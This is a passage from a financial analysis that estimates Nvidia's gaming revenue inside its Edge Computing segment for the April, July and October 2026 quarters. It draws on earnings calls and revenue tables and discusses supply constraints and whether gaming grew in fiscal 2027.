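Graphics grew by $589 million and Edge Computing by $556 million, so the simplest explanation is that nearly all the growth came from products in both categories. Cars and robots probably contributed little. Workstation cards are the most likely source, since Nvidia said consumer demand had fallen. This supports the assumption behind the estimate of $3.4–3.7 billion but does not narrow the range.

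Graphics revenue rose 58% from April 2025 to April 2026, but this is poor evidence of a boom in GeForce sales. The increase of $2,592 million was almost twice the increase in Edge Computing revenue, and much of the difference must have come from products that Nvidia sells for data centers, such as RTX PRO server cards.

### The August and November results

In August, Nvidia reported Edge Computing revenue of $7.2 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 July, up 13% from the previous quarter and 27% from a year earlier. It listed nine other highlights for the category, none of which mentioned GeForce. The closest to gaming were RTX Spark, a chip for Windows PCs that Nvidia announced with Microsoft, and software for running AI models on RTX hardware. In May, by contrast, Nvidia had mentioned new versions of DLSS.

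Kress left gaming and consumer PCs out of her opening remarks on the August call, according to the *Q2 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and did not give the Edge Computing total. She said Nvidia expected "extreme pricing conditions in memory" to lower its gross margin from 75% to 74% in the October quarter and to 71–72% in the January quarter. She expected the margin to recover slightly in fiscal 2028, with price increases taking effect in the first quarter, which begins in February 2027. She did not say which products would cost more.

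On 17 November, Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the October quarter, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* for Jon Peddie Research, calculated that the rest of the company brought in about $8.2 billion. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's filing, gave the same figure for Edge Computing, up 42% from a year earlier. Revenue was up about 14% from the July quarter.

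Edge Computing was therefore growing faster in the autumn, while graphics card shipments were falling. Gaming revenue would have matched the $4.3 billion of a year earlier if Edge Computing's other products brought in about $3.9 billion, nearly twice as much as in January. If they brought in less, gaming revenue rose from a year earlier.

The next table extends the estimate of gaming revenue, in billions of dollars, to all three quarters. Gaming is Edge Computing revenue minus everything else in that category, which is assumed to have grown from its January level of $2.1 billion by the same percentage each quarter.

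| Quarterly growth of everything else | Gaming, April quarter | Gaming, July quarter | Gaming, October quarter | Three quarters together, compared with a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.4 | +15% |
| 20% | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 | +3% |
| 30% | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 | −11% |
| 40% | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 | −27% |

Everything else grew by an average of about 24% a quarter between July 2025 and January 2026, so the 20% and 30% rows are the most realistic. Gaming grows slightly in the 20% row and shrinks by a tenth in the 30% row. The 30% row fits Kress's description of the April quarter better, but everything else may not have kept growing at the same rate.

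Gaming revenue may have risen after April. The industry shipped more graphics cards in the second calendar quarter, and Nvidia may have charged board partners more for each GPU as prices rose from August. However, workstation sales could have kept growing quickly, and any RTX Spark sales would also have added to Edge Computing revenue. The range for gaming revenue in the October quarter is therefore wide, and $3.6 billion is about as plausible as $4.6 billion.

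### Whether supply loosened

Kress had expected gaming supply to be very tight for "a couple quarters", but it does not seem to have loosened after July. Graphics card shipments fell in the third calendar quarter while prices rose, and in October Nvidia still described RTX 5080 supply as constrained.

The shortage worsened only after the two quarters she had said would be tight, almost the reverse of what she had predicted. She had made growth conditional on things improving by the end of the year, and by early December they had not. Her August forecast of a supply bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028 covered the whole company, mainly its AI systems.

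### The unanswered question about growth

Kress had told Stacy Rasgon in February that Nvidia would get back to him on whether gaming could grow in fiscal 2027. Rasgon was one of eight analysts who asked questions on the May call, but he asked how Nvidia sorted cloud companies into its new data center categories. None of the others asked about gaming, and Kress did not bring up the forecast.

She did not return to it in her opening remarks in August either. On that call Nvidia predicted that revenue for the business as a whole would grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028. Huang said the company had never before given guidance a year in advance.

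Fiscal 2027 ends on 31 January 2027, but the results may not show whether gaming revenue grew, because Nvidia no longer publishes a figure to compare with the previous year's $16.0 billion. Edge Computing revenue will almost certainly show strong growth, since it reached about $21.8 billion in the first three quarters, nearly matching the $22.2 billion in revenue from the same products in all of fiscal 2026.

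Gaming revenue is much less certain to beat the previous year's total. If everything else grew by 20% a quarter through October, gaming would need about $3.4 billion in the final quarter to do so. That is less than the $3.7 billion it earned in the last holiday quarter, and this year's holiday quarter is a week longer. If everything else grew by 30% a quarter, gaming would need about $5.1 billion, more than any quarterly gaming revenue Nvidia has published.
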